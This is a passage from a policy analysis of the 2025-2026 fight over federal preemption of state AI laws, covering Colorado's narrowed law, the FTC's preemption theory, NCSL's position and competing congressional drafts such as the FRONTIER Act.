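It is also unclear how far the case stems from the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not immediately respond when asked whether the suit was part of the work the order had called for. The department's announcement quoted the heads of its civil rights and civil divisions and did not mention the task force. In June the Associated Press still reported that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law, which is true only if joining a company's suit does not count. NCSL and its partners were right to expect litigation, but six months after the order the only known case was one that a private company had started.

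After the department stepped in, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction, Jenner & Block reported. Weeks before the law was to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended, though the replacement presumably removed much of what was in dispute.

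Federal pressure probably contributed to Colorado's decision to narrow its law, and the result resembles the weakening of protections that the signers had warned about. But Colorado also had other reasons to act. Proskauer describes efforts to amend the law and postpone its start, and takes xAI's suit as a sign of growing concern that those efforts would not succeed in time. The legislators might well have narrowed the law without the order. Whether Coloradans lost a protection depends partly on how good the old law was, and its critics thought it would make AI systems less accurate.

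The dispute continued after Colorado narrowed its law. The FTC (2026) proposed its policy statement that summer and took comments until 31 July. It argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme. Arnold & Porter read the proposal as suggesting that even Colorado's replacement law may be preempted.

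The FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, as PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* explains, so the FTC has to show a direct conflict. Its argument is weak here because the supposed deception is altering outputs without telling customers. A company that disclosed how it had adjusted its system to comply with Colorado law could seemingly obey both governments. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, similarly objected that the FTC had not shown how complying with state law deceives anyone, and added that the agency lacks authority to preempt state laws.

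### What the states did next

The order does not seem to have slowed state legislatures much. EPIC's *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026) counted about 1,400 AI bills introduced in 2026 by July, compared with more than 1,200 in all of 2025. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June that the increase included bills by Republicans. In Illinois, a bill sponsored by the Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen passed almost unanimously. It requires developers of the most advanced models to have independent auditors check that they follow their own safety policies.

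These counts show that the order did not deter legislators from taking up AI, but they don't rule out an effect on what legislators wrote. EPIC estimates that more than 80 percent of introduced bills go no further. The Associated Press also found that legislators had turned from broad measures, such as liability for biased systems, to more targeted ones. It attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise stopped the broad bills as too hard on the industry. Fear of the order may also have contributed to the change.

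The White House applied more direct pressure in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House called the bill unfixable, and he withdrew it in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring it back in the coming session. The White House did not need the order's legal mechanisms to oppose a bill in a state its own party controls, so a count of lawsuits or lost grants would miss this kind of pressure.

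The president did not grant the five associations' request for reconsideration. The FTC was still acting on the order's instructions in the summer of 2026, and in September NTIA had not yet finished the guidance meant to carry out the broadband condition. It is less clear whether the administration ever took up the proposed working group. In June the White House said it was "eager to work with partners", but it was talking about enacting its own framework. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and states were still writing their own.

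## NCSL's case for partnership and the case for one national rule

NCSL's slogan of November 2025, "partnership, not preemption", stands for an argument that also runs through its letters and policies. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. States are already legislating on AI.
2. Congress has set no comparable protections.
3. State legislatures can adapt their laws faster than Congress can, and can fit them to local needs.
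4. Federal rules written without consulting the states will be worse.
5. Therefore federal law should complement state law, not displace it.

If the first four claims are true, they are good reasons for Congress to consult the states and to leave state laws alone until it has a replacement. They do not show that Congress should never override a state AI law, because 50 different rules could be worse than one mediocre rule on some subjects. NCSL's conclusion also depends on AI raising no such subjects, which its opponents deny.

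R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter to Congress dated 28 January 2026, is the main statement of the opposing case. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, led the effort, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. The signers asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws temporarily while it develops a national framework, but they did not identify the laws or propose a time limit.

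### The cost of complying with many laws

The coalition sees the number of states legislating as the problem. Its members argue that inconsistent rules raise compliance costs, which companies pass on to customers. Large companies may be able to absorb those costs, but start-ups often cannot, so state laws meant to restrain the biggest developers could protect those developers from competition.

The signers cite hundreds of state bills, which overstates the burden because most bills fail, and they do not estimate what the enacted laws cost. That cost also depends on whether the laws conflict or merely overlap. If five states require a chatbot to disclose that it is not a person, one disclosure may satisfy them all. Other requirements are difficult to meet together. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1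 December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

The AI policy text that went to NCSL's annual meeting in July 2026 asks Congress to keep federal reporting rules from being too burdensome, but it proposes nothing to limit the combined burden of state laws. In its insurance policy, however, NCSL endorses an interstate commission that makes decisions on life insurance products under uniform national standards. States could agree on common definitions and disclosures for AI in a similar way, without a federal override. But that would take years of negotiation, and any state that wanted different rules could stay out.

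### Competitiveness and the gap in federal law

Supporters of preemption also dispute that the lack of a federal AI statute leaves people unprotected. The coalition points out that existing laws and federal agencies would keep operating during a pause on state rules. It adds that fragmented regulation disadvantages the United States against foreign competitors. On this view, federal restraint may be a sensible policy rather than a gap for states to fill.

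The point about existing law is partly right, since fraud committed with AI is still fraud. But such laws mostly apply after someone has been harmed, and they generally do not require developers to test a model before release. The claim about competitiveness is harder to assess because the signers give no example of an American company that became less competitive abroad because of a state AI law. In its internet policy, NCSL shares the concern that ill-conceived over-regulation could hurt the country's ability to compete globally, but its AI policy does not address the issue.

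The coalition's weakest claim is that a pause would give Congress space to write a national framework. State laws do not prevent Congress from legislating. If anything, they give AI companies a reason to support a federal bill, and a pause would weaken that reason. Congress has also been slow. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. A pause could easily end without federal rules.

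### Large states, local needs and interstate models

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before the law took effect. This gives some support to NCSL's claim that legislatures can adapt quickly, but it also shows that a state can get a law wrong the first time.

The claim about local needs is easier to challenge. The coalition warns that a few states could in effect set national standards, because AI systems operate across state borders. A company that offers one product nationwide may follow California's law everywhere, and people in Utah would then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. This objection is strong because NCSL itself appeals to democracy, and Utahns do elect members of Congress. NCSL's AI policy does not address this objection, perhaps because NCSL's members include both the large states and the states that would have to live with their choices.

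NCSL's demand for a partnership does not settle whether the resulting federal law should preempt state laws. State legislators may well improve a federal bill by pointing out problems they have already encountered. But Congress could consult them thoroughly and still decide that a single national rule is best because AI crosses state lines.

### Whether NCSL opposes all preemption

NCSL accepts preemption in exceptional cases under its federalism policy, and its internet policy comes close to accepting it for data privacy. In the 2024 version of that policy, NCSL opposed "blanket" preemption of state privacy laws but recognized that the interstate nature of the internet may create a need for uniformity. It also urged Congress to consider comprehensive legislation in setting any national standard.

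In August 2025, NCSL kept its concession on uniformity and added support for strong federal privacy standards that states could build on. The AI directive in the same policy book contains no concession on uniformity.

The July 2026 text of NCSL's AI policy supports federal regulation of the largest developers, as long as states can add their own requirements. It now asks Congress to require reporting on models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of the most advanced systems would also have to evaluate them before deployment for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone cause chemical or biological harm. NCSL still opposes any preemption and asks for savings clauses, which expressly preserve state laws.

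It is hard to see why privacy might need uniform rules and AI never would. AI services reach users over the same internet, so NCSL's reason for the privacy concession applies to them too. The difference may be tactical, since NCSL wrote the AI directive during a fight over a moratorium, when it had little reason to mention exceptions. An absolute position is less useful in negotiations over a serious federal standard, because Congress cannot learn from it which state powers matter most to legislatures.

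### A chatbot rule and a rule for the largest developers

Two hypothetical state laws show where NCSL's argument is strong and where it is weak. The first requires chatbots to remind children that they are talking to software and to direct a child who mentions suicide to a crisis line. The second bars developers of the largest models from releasing a new one until an independent auditor has tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

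NCSL's argument works well for the chatbot law. A company can apply the law only to users in one state, and other states can see whether it helps before they copy it. If the law works badly, children elsewhere are mostly unaffected. Companies would still have to spend money on compliance, especially if states required different ways of checking a child's age. A federal minimum that let states go further would keep most of the benefit of state experiments.

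The auditing law is different because a developer does not train a separate model for each state. If one large state delays a release, the developer may delay it for the whole country. If the developer instead releases the model everywhere else, people in the strict state are still exposed to any weapon someone builds with it in another state. One national test makes more sense here, provided Congress requires one. If Congress only overrides the state law, no one has to do the test.

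Uniformity also matters less for disclosure rules than for rules that can block a release. A developer could satisfy several states with one published safety plan, as long as the states required roughly the same contents.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI safety bill the White House opposed, proposes a similar division. At the December panel, he argued that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, Keith reported. Since he proposed a state bill, he presumably thinks states should act on those risks until Congress does. NCSL's policy does not divide authority this way.

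### How the argument applies to later federal proposals

In December 2025 NCSL rejected a federal package of child-safety bills. This is harder to defend than its opposition to the summer moratorium, because a child-safety package, unlike the moratorium, offers federal protections. But leaving room for state rules also makes sense for child safety. NCSL's internet policy already asked for federal standards that states could exceed, and for state lawmakers to take part in hearings and review draft language on children's safety.

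The White House framework of 20 March 2026 would go further in limiting the states, but it is a set of recommendations to Congress and creates no immediate compliance obligations (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). Under the framework, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, Congress would preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and bar states from regulating AI development or penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States would keep generally applicable laws that protect children and consumers, their zoning powers, and rules for their own use of AI.

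This framework would almost certainly preempt the auditing law. It might also preempt the chatbot law, because a law written specifically for chatbots may not count as "generally applicable". In return, the White House would offer protections for children, including parental controls and safeguards against self-harm. It also recommended that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, a weaker measure than the mandatory evaluations in NCSL's July policy. NCSL's 2025 directive opposed this kind of preemption even when it came with federal protections.

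The Great American AI Act challenges NCSL's argument more seriously because it would pair preemption with federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Its main provisions cover transparency, audits and preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption would last three years. The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Congress had to decide whether to build a clear national framework. They noted that Trump had just signed an order asking, but not requiring, developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review.

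The draft would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development" but not laws on how people use AI, according to Rozen (2026), in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*. That would seem to block the auditing law and spare the chatbot law, much as Fiefia would prefer. But the boundary is unclear, because a company could comply with the chatbot law either by adding a filter to a finished product or by retraining the model. If a court saw the law as regulating how developers train models, the draft could block it too.

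NCSL does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states, writing as individuals, opposed it in a letter of 16 June. Senators Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to MacKenzie in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the lawmakers objected that the draft would "freeze a sweeping set of state laws" while the technology was changing rapidly. That describes a much broader preemption than a ban on regulating model development. Under either reading, the objection to a three-year freeze is sound if the federal rules turn out to be weak or quickly go out of date.

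On 23 July, Obernolte followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose cosponsors included Trahan. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). NCSL's policy, which went to its members days later, includes several of the same proposals. The two sides mostly agree on what the largest developers should do, but still disagree on whether states may require more.

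By September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If Congress enacted it, NCSL could no longer say that Congress had set no comparable protections. It would have to argue instead that states need room to respond to new risks, which is a good argument for letting states regulate chatbots but a weaker one for letting them regulate the release of the largest models.

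### Preemption after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A moratorium alone now has little chance, but a federal standard that overrides some state laws is still possible. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI more heavily, but that their bills would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats may need to offer Trump something for his signature, and preemption is an obvious candidate.

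At the December panel, people on different sides discussed what such a standard might contain. Schruers said the industry wanted a "harmonized national approach" rather than preemption for its own sake. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, proposed that Congress adopt the strongest protections states have already passed and let ordinary conflict preemption handle direct contradictions between state and federal law. His proposal is close to NCSL's idea of a federal baseline. It would not fully satisfy the industry, because conflict preemption would not resolve contradictions between state laws that are each consistent with federal law.

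If the FRONTIER Act or any other AI bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though the elections could eventually bring a federal standard.
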